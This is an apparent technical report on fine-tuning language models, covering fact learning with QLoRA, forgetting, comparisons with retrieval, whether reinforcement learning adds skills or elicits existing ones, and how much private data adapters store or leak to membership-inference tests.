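An adapter that learns a company's facts is less useful if it makes the model worse at everything else. Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*. QLoRA is a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen base model to save memory during training. The researchers took map data for 14 small cities from OpenStreetMap, a public map that volunteers maintain, and replaced every name with a code so that Qwen3-4B couldn't already know any of the answers. The facts included which city a place belongs to and which road is nearest to it.

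The training set had 1,938 examples, and the test set had 900 questions that asked about the same facts in different words. The untrained model answered 9.9 percent of them correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. Zheng and colleagues also gave each trained model five general tests, covering programming, following instructions, truthfulness, general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives results from the point in training where each model came closest to answering 95 percent of the map questions correctly.

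| Training method | Map questions answered correctly | Share of the base model's general score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 76.1% | 96.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 8 | 79.4% | 97.5% |
| QLoRA, rank 16 | 93.3% | 89.9% |
| QLoRA, rank 32 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| QLoRA, rank 64 | 90.4% | 38.8% |

Rank 16 looks like the best compromise. Going from there to rank 32 added about one point of map knowledge but reduced the model's general ability by another sixth. The collapse at rank 64 may be due to the learning rate rather than the number of facts learned. Figuerola Hurtado found that raising the rank from 128 to 256 at the same learning rate lowered accuracy, but halving the learning rate then brought accuracy above its earlier level. Tuning the learning rate for each rank might avoid some of the damage in the table.

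Zheng and colleagues also trained the same base model on 94,000 mathematics examples. At ranks 16 and 32, it kept 97 to 98 percent of its general score, even though the training set was almost fifty times larger. They suggest that pretraining already supports the mathematics, while linking a meaningless code to a particular road requires larger changes to the weights. Their explanation agrees with the superficial alignment hypothesis about mathematics, but the road codes show that an adapter can also hold many associations that were not in the base model.

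Companies seldom learn all their facts at once, so O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on twenty facts in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before training the next. They then tested the model on the first nineteen facts under strict grading. It answered 1 percent of the questions correctly after training on repeated statements and 46 percent after training on varied examples. Three kinds of distillation, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that had the fact in its prompt, scored between 13 and 31 percent.

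A further experiment varied how the model was taught an original fact and ten later ones. Only the later training clearly affected how well the model recalled the original fact. When the later facts were taught with varied examples, the model answered 44 to 48 percent of questions about the original fact correctly. When they were taught with repeated statements, it answered 8 to 9 percent correctly, even if the original fact had been taught with varied examples. So a company that trains its first adapter carefully could still undo that work by adding a few later facts with repeated statements.

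Fine-tuning can also damage facts a model learned in pretraining. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia, linking two facts if they share a person, place or thing. They used LoRA to replace a true fact with a false one, such as that Lyon is the capital of France. They then tested facts up to five links away that the model had previously answered correctly. Across four models of up to 31 billion weights, about 36 percent of those answers became wrong. Facts about widely mentioned things were damaged most. Training the model to keep its original answers on a small set of popular facts reduced the damage.

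These figures are alarming for anyone who wants to update a model by fine-tuning, but they come from a harsh test. Zhang and colleagues trained the models on claims that contradicted their earlier training, and most of O'Neill and colleagues' invented facts also contradicted it. A fact such as the price of a spare part contradicts nothing in the base model. Zheng and colleagues' map facts are closer to this kind of fact, and training on them at low ranks did little harm.

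### Training compared with looking things up

Fine-tuning outperformed retrieval in a later test by Figuerola Hurtado, in contrast to Ovadia and colleagues' comparison. The test used 2,009 questions about the 15 documents, and the fine-tuned adapter correctly answered 84.2 percent of those about facts in the training data. The untrained model scored 58.9 percent with a conventional keyword search that placed five passages in its prompt, and 65.6 percent when given the passage containing the answer.

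The retrieval score of 65.6 percent looks suspiciously low. A model given the right passage would normally do much better, as O'Neill and colleagues' 91 percent suggests. The scoring program accepted an answer if it contained the expected words, formed part of them or overlapped with them closely enough. The adapter had learned to answer in the same short style as the answer key, while the untrained model used its own phrasing and could lose points for a correct answer. Figuerola Hurtado acknowledges this and treats the retrieval score as a lower bound. The search put the right passage among the top five for 86 percent of questions, so a model that answered correctly whenever it had the right passage would have scored slightly higher than the adapter's 84.2 percent. The adapter's score also covers only facts that had been picked out for training, whereas a search can find sentences that nobody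 turned into questions.

Training on new facts evidently doesn't have to make a model invent answers to questions it can't answer. The test included questions about facts the adapter had never seen, which it was supposed to decline to answer. Its overall score of 85.7 percent was higher than its score on known facts, so it must have correctly declined more than 85.7 percent of those questions.

Back and colleagues compared the methods on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts, where an answer may depend on several passages.

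| What the model had to work with | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.0% | 26.1% |
| One adapter trained on the text | 42.4% | 44.1% |
| Retrieved passages | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| The whole text in the prompt | 70.2% | 72.9% |
| The whole text and three merged adapters | 69.2% | 76.3% |

The adapters stored some useful information, but far less than the text provides. Back and colleagues conclude that adapters work best as a supplement to text in the prompt. Their results support this for Qwen3-8B, but Llama-3.1-8B did slightly better with the text alone. Their results for one adapter combined with retrieved passages are hard to interpret because, on QuALITY, they match the results for the adapter alone to two decimal places in all four models tested, which looks more like an error than a real result.

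A model with an adapter answers faster than one with the text in its prompt, because it doesn't have to process thousands of extra tokens for every question. Back and colleagues found this when they asked 30 questions in a row about one story, though loading and merging several adapters used up part of the time saved.

### A fictional law firm

Harvey and Engram, a start-up that trains models on organizations' internal knowledge, have tried to combine training with retrieval. They invented a law firm, Calderwood & Harkness, with 46 clients, 266 legal matters and 9,288 files totaling 108 million tokens. A typical task is to find the antitrust matters that regulators cleared and the documents that prove it. Often there is no keyword to search for, and the files are far too long to read in full.

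Julio Pereyra and Grupen (2026), in *LAB*, report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, using search alone, took five minutes or more on each of these tasks and met about half the criteria. The models mostly reasoned correctly about what they found but stopped looking too soon. On tasks that called for a long list of matters or documents, neither model ever produced a complete answer. Julio Pereyra and Grupen think the models lacked an overall picture of the firm's files, so they couldn't tell when there was more to find.

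Engram's founders argue in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that keeping everything and rereading it for each question is expensive and confuses models. For the law firm, Engram had Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, explore the files beforehand and condense what it found into about a million tokens of structured notes. The model was then trained on material it had generated, using distillation and reinforcement learning. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* reports that the share of criteria met rose by more than 15 percent and the share of tasks completed by nearly 10 percent, without specifying whether these are percentage points. Token use per completed task fell by 58 percent. The resulting model was competitive with the leading general models at a tenth of the cost per question.

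The model had its notes and could still search the files, so this result does not prove that a model can absorb a law firm's files into its weights. Even a model without the fine-tuning might have done much better with a million tokens of well-organized notes, less than one percent of the original material.

Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) separates the effect of training from that of notes. A different agent wrote the notes beforehand. During training, the notes and prompt stayed fixed while reinforcement learning with LoRA changed the model's weights. The untrained model got the same notes and a prompt that an automatic method had already improved. Training added 7 to 20 percentage points of accuracy in three settings: the fictional law firm, the data warehouse of a fictional office-supplies business, and Engram's own workspace in Notion, an app for shared documents.

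So training contributes something that notes and a good prompt do not. To find out what, Engram kept editing the notes after training ended. After 23 million tokens of edits, the model trained on the original notes still beat the untrained one. Its lead should have shrunk if it had mainly memorized the notes' contents. Engram concludes that the model had learned how to use notes, including which ones to read and when to check them against the original files. In one example, a new engineer asks which setup instructions to follow. The agent reads in the notes that one document has replaced another, then opens the current document to check the details.

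This training did more to improve the model's access to facts than to add to the facts it stores. The same may not be true of the earlier law firm model, which also went through distillation and may hold more of the firm's knowledge in its weights. Both accounts come from companies with a product to sell, but the law firm's files and tasks are public, so others can repeat the test.

### Where the facts go, and where the secret goes with them

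For the manufacturer with 5,000 negotiated prices, a searchable table is the better choice. Prices must be exact, and an adapter that gets 93 percent of them right would misquote 350 parts. Prices also change, and correcting one in a table affects nothing else, while correcting one in the weights takes more training, which may alter other prices. With a table, the software can check whether a customer is allowed to see a price before putting it in the prompt, whereas an adapter trained on every price could reveal any of them to any customer.

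Deleting a fact is also harder when it is stored in the model's weights. O'Neill and colleagues examined 54 cases in which a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact. In the median case, 69 percent of the increase in the original statement's probability remained. A model that fails every question about a former customer may therefore still contain evidence of what it learned.

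Fine-tuning is well suited to adding knowledge that changes slowly and matters in almost every conversation, such as an insurer's standard policy terms or the names and purposes of a manufacturer's machines. If a 20,000-token handbook goes into the prompt for 100,000 questions a month, the model processes 2 billion tokens of the same text, and training an adapter on the handbook could avoid most of that. The material should be small enough for a low-rank adapter, and someone has to turn it into varied questions and answers. The model should still be able to look up exact wording and rare details.

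A company that keeps its facts in a searchable store needs to protect the store most. A thief could use the stolen files with any model, including future ones, but an adapter trained to search them is of little use without them. If the company instead trains private facts into an adapter, it has to guard the adapter as carefully as the documents themselves and should be cautious about installing copies on customers' devices. A rival couldn't rebuild such an adapter from public sources.

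The notes in Engram's approach are a third thing to protect. A million tokens of notes take up about four megabytes of plain text, which a person or any language model can read without the base model or the adapter. Engram estimates that training the adapter costs between 5 and 30 percent as much as building a good set of notes, so a thief who could copy only one file would gain the most from the notes.

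## Whether fine-tuning adds skills or makes existing ones reliable

Engram's model learned to use its notes. That is a skill, and it is harder to tell where a model got a skill than where it got a fact. A base model that has never seen a manufacturer's prices can only guess them, but it may solve a hard mathematics problem once in fifty attempts without further training. If fine-tuning raises that to thirty in fifty, the model is much more useful, but the training may not have taught it anything new. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for bringing out an ability that a model already has but seldom shows.

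### Counting attempts

To distinguish elicitation from new skill, researchers often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that solves a problem in 2 percent of attempts has about an 87 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts (pass@100 = 1 − 0.98^100). Fine-tuning that raises its success rate on a single attempt to 60 percent may therefore only have made an existing skill more reliable.

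The formula works for one problem at a time. A model that always solves two problems out of a hundred and never solves the others also averages 2 percent, but its pass@100 is still 2 percent. Researchers therefore have to sample many attempts at every problem. They usually draw n attempts, more than k, count the number c that are correct, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one attempt in four is correct, three of the six possible pairs include it, so pass@2 is 50 percent.

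If fine-tuning adds skills, the fine-tuned model should stay ahead of its base model no matter how many attempts each gets. If fine-tuning only makes existing skills reliable, the base model should catch up as the number of attempts grows.

### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

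In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems and on 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Practiced problems, 1 attempt | Practiced problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
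| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled first-attempt success on new problems, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell by about five points. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later.

A model given so many attempts might reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. For 24 of the base model's 25 problems, at least one attempt used sound reasoning throughout. On a 30-question competition paper, the base model solved all 19 questions that the trained model solved, plus four more. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions its base could already produce, an effect researchers call sharpening.

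This is partly because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. With eight attempts per problem, as in these runs, a model with a 2 percent chance of success on each attempt finds a correct solution about 15 percent of the time. A model with a one-in-a-million chance almost never finds one, so there is nothing to reinforce. Making one successful approach more likely also makes others less likely, including some that the model may need for different problems.

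Fine-tuning on another model's solutions can do more than make existing skills reliable. Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Their conclusion that training only sharpens existing skills therefore applies to reinforcement learning, not to fine-tuning in general.

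### Longer training

The training runs may have been too short. Researchers at NVIDIA developed ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning, and argued that it could teach a model to solve problems its base model could not, particularly in fields where the base model was weak.

NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training of this kind. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on about 136,000 problems, using roughly 16,000 GPU hours. To keep the model from converging too early on one kind of answer, they encouraged varied attempts and penalized it for moving far from a reference copy, which they periodically replaced with a newer version. First-attempt scores rose by an average of 14.7 percent in mathematics and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Some of the improvement on puzzles came from formatting, because the untrained model had marked its answers incorrectly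 even on easy arithmetic. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made little progress.

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared ProRL models with their base model, using up to thousands of attempts per question. Four of them had helped develop ProRL. The later of the two ProRL models solved 48 questions that the base model never did, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Luck affects both numbers, since a model with a one-in-5,000 chance of solving a question on each attempt may or may not succeed in a few thousand attempts. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses.

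Results varied by puzzle. On a hard task about coloring the points of a network, ProRL raised first-attempt success from 12 to 96 percent, but both the ProRL and base models reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the ProRL model led the base model by 28 to 4 percent on the first attempt, but the base model led by 40 to 30 percent after 1,024 attempts. On three other puzzles, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead through the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training therefore extended what the model could do on some tasks, but the overall range of questions it could solve shrank.

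Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same dataset separately with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, the reinforcement-trained model solved 40.8 percent on the first attempt, and the supervised model solved 36.0 percent. With 256 attempts at each question, the supervised model solved 66.9 percent, the base model 63.2 percent and the reinforcement-trained model 55.1 percent.

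### Whether a falling score hides new skills

A model can gain some skills while it loses others. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that this happens because training continues on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of eight will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 and can only narrow the range of solutions the model tries.

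In one experiment, researchers trained a Qwen mathematics model on about 7,500 problems, going through the set twenty times. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, first-attempt success on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, but more stopped being solvable. When Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the base model's. The model had no successful attempts to copy on these problems, but training made the failed attempts less likely and so made other approaches more likely.

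Failing a problem 256 times doesn't prove that a base model lacks the skill to solve it, because a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 77 percent of the time. The gains over the base model were also small. The paper's recommended method matched the base model's pass@256 or beat it by at most 0.4 points on three tests, and its ten-point gain on the fourth came from three questions out of 30. The results are stronger evidence that careful training can preserve a base model's range than that such training greatly extends it.

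Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a more favorable result from a much larger model. Both average performance and best-of-K performance, which counts the best of K attempts, rose throughout reinforcement learning. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model was finding more correct solutions, not just choosing more consistently among those it already had.

The smaller K is, the weaker this result is as evidence of new skills. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 2 to 60 percent, its pass@8 rises from 15 to more than 99 percent, even if the training only made an existing skill more reliable. Cursor's curves also cover only the reinforcement learning stage, so they don't compare Composer 2 with the original Kimi model. The earlier stages may have added skills too.

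Still, Cursor's training could plausibly have done more than the training in the mathematics experiments. Cursor never trained on the same problem twice and favored harder problems as training went on, which should reduce the overtraining that Chen, Zheng and colleagues describe. Its model also receives the results of its commands as it works and can adjust its approach. Yue and colleagues had suggested that this kind of interaction might let reinforcement learning go beyond the base model's abilities.

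The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) and the share solved at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32). If the model had first learned from worked solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

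### New combinations of old skills

Most practical work combines several skills, and a model may have each of them without being able to use them together. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with invented biographies, so that no model could have seen the facts before. One question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to recall the partner and the partner's occupation from training.

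Cheng and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach a small Qwen model two separate skills, recalling facts from its weights and using facts in a prompt. They then used reinforcement learning on questions that needed both. The resulting model outperformed the version without reinforcement learning even when both had 512 attempts at each question. When supervised fine-tuning had used the combined questions from the start, the version without reinforcement learning caught up at about 32 attempts. That version had learned particular patterns of question. It answered 90 percent of questions correctly when the pattern was familiar, but only 18 percent when they involved a type of relationship it had never practiced.

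*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared models trained by reinforcement learning on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, with models trained on chains of operations. Training on single operations wasn't enough to teach the models to chain them, but training on chains taught both the operations and how to chain them. The tasks are artificial and the models are small, but the results suggest that training can add a skill the base model lacks by combining skills it has.

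In long tasks, making each step more reliable can amount to adding a new ability. Suppose a job takes 100 steps, and the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time. It will finish about one job in 38,000 without an error, and it has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding even once in 256 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 99 percent per step, it will finish 37 percent of jobs on the first attempt. Measured by pass@256 for the whole job, the model has gained a skill, though it could already do every step.

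### What thirteen numbers can change

Another argument for elicitation is that the reward carries little information. Morris and colleagues point out that a pass-or-fail grade provides at most one bit per attempt, and less when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds 2 percent of the time, for example, each grade provides about 0.14 bits on average. The 90,000 graded attempts in one of their training runs therefore supplied at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A worked solution contains far more information, but much of it is about wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is correct.

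A model can still learn a lot when each attempt gives it little information. AlphaGo Zero started with no experience of Go and became stronger than any human player by learning from wins and losses. But it had millions of weights in which to store what it learned, while the smallest adapters can store almost nothing.

The adapter with thirteen trained numbers uses a method called TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix W as follows:

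W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the base model's matrix. V describes the input patterns the matrix responds to most strongly, U describes the resulting outputs, and Σ gives their strengths. Morris and colleagues kept only two patterns per matrix in their main experiments. The matrices P₁ to P_u are small, random and fixed, so training adjusts only the coefficients v₁ to v_u, which many matrices share. For comparison, *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that an ordinary rank-1 LoRA adapter for the same Qwen2.5-7B model has about 2.5 million trained numbers.

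The best-known result, a rise from 76 to 91 percent on the school mathematics test GSM8K, probably exaggerates the effect of training the thirteen numbers. In a second experiment, a model with thirteen trained numbers scored 91.8 percent. Morris and colleagues compared this with the untrained model's score of 88.2 percent, which they took from an earlier study of the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the gain was less than four points. Much of the original 15-point gain may therefore come from how the untrained model was prompted or scored.

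The second experiment trained on harder problems and covered six tests. The average score was 40.3 percent before fine-tuning, 50.1 after training thirteen numbers, 53.2 after training 196, and 55.2 after training all 7.6 billion weights. The different test setup may again account for part of the gain over the base model. But training 196 numbers came within two points of training every weight, so the base model must already have had nearly everything the fully trained model needed for these problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may mostly change the style of the answers, for instance by making the model reason at greater length.

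The tests covered only mathematics, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do as well. A version of Qwen specialized in mathematics scored 40 percent on a difficult competition exam after full training and 26.7 percent with 392 trained numbers. The difference is only four questions, but it may mean that harder problems require larger changes.

### Abilities that a model's answers don't show

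Pass@k can also fail to detect an ability. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses will almost certainly be right at least once in ten attempts, so repeated sampling can't show whether it knows the answer. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) looked inside the network instead.

Laubrock showed German texts to six open base models and their post-trained versions and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. He also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the right answer from the numbers inside the network. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, while the models' own answers separated them poorly and often ranked the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. Post-training made the answers worse on average, though the information was still in the network.

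In another task, the models had to judge whether statements were true, including ones containing "not". Probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers. Post-training largely corrected this.

To find where the change occurred, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another, and copied internal states between versions. He also tested two models on the authorship task after each stage of training, using copies their developers had published. The change came from supervised fine-tuning, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. From the middle of the network onward, he could transfer the change by copying the states for the words after the text, such as the question, but not by copying the states for the text itself. Training had changed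 how the model used its representation of the text to answer the question, while leaving the representation mostly unchanged.

This partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis, since the information was present before post-training. But Laubrock considers the change more than superficial because it isn't confined to the last stages of processing and can make a judgment much better or worse. Trying to reproduce post-training by replacing only the final output matrix would miss changes that begin in the early layers.

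*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that reinforcement learning in arithmetic changed which answers the model gave, but not how it represented errors in its reasoning.

A small amount of data can change how a model uses what it represents. When Laubrock added 2,000 labeled news texts to a model's fine-tuning data, the model became better at recognizing AI writing in newspapers and textbooks, but its judgments of chat messages were backwards. A company that brings out an ability this way should test it on every kind of material its customers will use.

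### What customers pay for

Most customers rely on a model's first attempt. If a model drafts the right legal memo once in fifty attempts, a lawyer would have to read many wrong drafts to find it, and might not recognize it. An agent that issues refunds can't try fifty times and keep the best result. Training that raises the first-attempt success rate from 2 to 60 percent can turn a useless product into a good one, whether or not it adds a skill.

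Where software can check the answers, a customer could run the base model until it succeeds. With a 2 percent success rate, that would take fifty attempts on average, compared with fewer than two for a trained model with a 60 percent success rate. If each attempt cost the same, the trained model would cost about one-thirtieth as much per solved problem. But a customer who can afford thousands of attempts at a very hard problem may do better with the base model. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training can remove the rare successes that make repeated attempts worthwhile.

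A rival can sometimes repeat the same training cheaply. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms and found that first-attempt success on new problems ranged only from 23.8 to 28.1 percent. A rival therefore wouldn't need to know which algorithm the owner had used. At $3 per GPU hour, the computing for even NVIDIA's prolonged training would cost about $48,000, not counting failed experiments. The rival would still need good problems and a way to grade the answers.

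The hard part of fine-tuning may be grading the model's outputs. Suppose a freight company trains a model to fill in customs declarations and rewards it according to ten years of records showing which declarations officials accepted. The public base model might produce an acceptable declaration once in twenty attempts. A rival could generate as many declarations as it liked, but without the records it would have no reliable way to pick out the good ones. If the model were instead rewarded for writing programs that pass a public set of tests, the rival could use the same tests to start training immediately.

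The freight company could estimate how much of its model's skill came from the base model by giving the base model several hundred attempts at each of the company's test cases. If the base model eventually solved nearly all of them, a rival with similar records could probably rebuild the adapter by reinforcement learning. If it solved few, the rival might also need expert examples or a carefully ordered set of easier problems. The rival might avoid needing either by buying access to the finished model and training on the declarations it produces.

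## What a delta reveals about its training data

A rival can get a model that fills in customs declarations by rebuilding the freight company's adapter. Stealing the original may also reveal traces of the declarations it was trained on, which record who shipped what to whom.

A delta can need to be kept secret for this reason even if it no longer improves performance. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an open model on 5,000 discharge letters, and a year later a new general model writes better letters without any fine-tuning. No competitor would now pay for the hospital's adapter, but the patients' diagnoses are still private, so the hospital still has to guard the file or delete every copy. The risk depends on how much of the letters the adapter stores and how much of that an outsider could extract.

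### How much an adapter can hold

To measure capacity, Tan and colleagues trained adapters on random sequences of 704 bits each, which left the adapters useless for any task, however much they held. If a model gives a sequence x the probability p(x), software can use the model to compress the sequence to ℓ(x) = −log₂ p(x) bits. The number of bits the adapter has stored is then

m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x))

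If a 704-bit random sequence compresses to 100 bits, the adapter has stored the other 604. Pretrained models start out worse than chance on random sequences because they assign higher probability to text that resembles language. The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits for an average random sequence, and training has to eliminate this excess before anything counts as stored. Tan and colleagues also scored random sequences that were not in the training data. The adapters saved less than a quarter of a bit on each, so the stored bits were specific to the training sequences.

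They then enlarged the training set until the number of stored bits stopped growing. An adapter with 197,000 trained numbers stored 620,000 bits when the data carried 1.4 million, but only 653,000 when the data carried 5.8 million. Full fine-tuning of the same small model stored 3.95 bits per trained number, compared with 2 to 3.4 for the LoRA adapters.

Capacity also depends on which part of the network the adapter changes. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. At the same size, an MLP adapter stored about 50 percent more than an attention adapter, and it stored more than four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B. Tan and colleagues suggest this is because an MLP adapter changes the network's state at a position directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over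 earlier tokens. Thinking Machines Lab had found that LoRA must be applied to the MLP layers to learn well, so a company that adapts those layers for better learning also gives its adapter more capacity to store private data.

The base model's knowledge doesn't help with this kind of storage. Tan and colleagues found that adapters stored as much on a network with random weights as on a pretrained one, once training could adjust the scale of the network's output.

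At 500 words each, the hospital's letters would take up about 15 megabytes as plain text, but a language model can compress ordinary prose to a fraction of its size. A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion weights can store an estimated 10 megabytes, so it would have room for all of them. The 10-megabyte estimate is an extrapolation from models with at most 1.5 billion weights, but it is more likely too low than too high, because the adapters were still storing more when training stopped.

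### Secrets under two kinds of training

An adapter with room for the letters doesn't necessarily store them. To find out how much ordinary training stores, Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B in two ways, with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. Under GRPO, the model answered each question eight times and received a reward for each correct answer.

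Most of the 2,000 training questions contained an invented personnel record and asked for one item in it, so the answer was in the prompt. A few asked for a secret, such as a user's code, that did not appear in any prompt. After training, the adapter trained with supervised fine-tuning and the one trained with reinforcement learning both answered every ordinary question correctly, so a performance test could not have distinguished them. But the supervised adapter had stored 92 percent of the bits of the two-digit secrets and 60 percent of the bits of the eight-digit ones, while the reinforcement learning adapter had stored none.

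The amount of a secret that supervised fine-tuning stored depended heavily on repetition. The last column below shows the rough chance that the model gives the whole secret when asked, calculated from the number of bits it hadn't stored.

| Secret | Times in the training data | Bits stored | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 4 | 5.4 of 6.6 | nearly 1 in 2 |
| Eight digits | 1 | 4.5 of 26.4 | 1 in 4 million |
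| Eight digits | 4 | 18.9 of 26.4 | 1 in 180 |
| Eight digits | 16 | 23.8 of 26.4 | 1 in 6 |

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer in the training data, even if the model would never have produced it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only whether its own attempts were right. The model made 1,536 attempts at each of the two-digit secrets that appeared most often, and got each one right at most ten times. It never produced a correct eight-digit number, so it was never rewarded for one.

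Reinforcement learning does store answers that the model often produces. On three-digit addition, which the base model could mostly do already, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO reached about the same accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. Each method used its customary learning rate, which was ten times higher for supervised fine-tuning. That may explain part of the difference on addition, but it hardly explains the result for secrets the model never produced.

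A company that uses reinforcement learning can't assume that its delta is free of private data. Many companies start with supervised fine-tuning, as Cursor did with Composer 2, and private data stored at that stage may survive the reinforcement learning that follows. A model that handles refunds also copies customers' names from the prompt into answers that earn rewards, so it produces those names often. The secrets in Tan and colleagues' experiment never appeared in a prompt, so the experiment doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning would store such names.

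These measurements are of how much an adapter stores, which can be far more than an attacker can extract. After an eight-digit number appeared once in the training data, the adapter held 4.5 bits of information about it, which still left about 4 million equally likely candidates.

### Telling whether a record was in the training set

Sometimes an outsider already has a record and wants to know only whether the owner trained on it. Trying to find out is called membership inference. If the training data came from an addiction clinic, confirming that someone's record was used reveals that they were a patient there. Fine-tuning tends to make the training records more probable, and if the base model is public, the outsider can compare a record's probability before and after fine-tuning.

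Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 10,000 short passages of news text and tried to distinguish these from 10,000 others. The table gives the share of training passages they detected while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
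| GPT-2 | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Guessing would detect 1 percent of the training passages, so the LoRA version of GPT-2 revealed almost nothing. But LoRA's protection weakened as the models got larger, and it also depended on the data. When a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 was trained on another collection of news, the same test detected 46.7 percent of the training passages.

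The significance of a 17.6 percent detection rate depends on what the outsider already suspects. If someone tests a million people's records, of which 10,000 were in the training set, the test will correctly flag 1,760 and wrongly flag 9,900, so most positive results will be false. But if there was already an even chance that a particular person's record was included, a positive result raises that chance to about 95 percent.

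In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) tried fifteen such tests on LoRA models. They measured how often each test ranked a training record above a record from outside the training set, which guessing would do 50 percent of the time. For a version of Llama 2 trained on medical exam questions, the best test scored 77.5 percent when it used the public base model for comparison and 68.9 percent without it. A company that builds on a public base therefore makes its training data easier to recognize. Too many passes through the data also increased the risk. The 77.5 percent came after three passes, and after ten the best tests were nearly perfect on some models.

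Adapter placement mattered here, as it did for storage. On a collection of news articles, the best test reached 75.5 percent against an adapter on the MLP layers and 59.7 percent against one of about the same size on the attention layers. Ran and colleagues also tried several defenses. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the adapter during training, lowered the risk considerably with little loss of quality. Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, did not both lower the risk and preserve quality.

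Hiding the weights makes these tests harder but doesn't always prevent them. The test by Ilić and colleagues requires only the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to each token of the record. Anyone who holds the adapter can calculate this, and some online services report it. In 2025, Ran and colleagues judged that the main commercial services did not reveal enough for such tests. A company that keeps its adapter on its own servers and returns only text is therefore much less exposed than one that publishes the adapter.

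### What the fine-tuning was about

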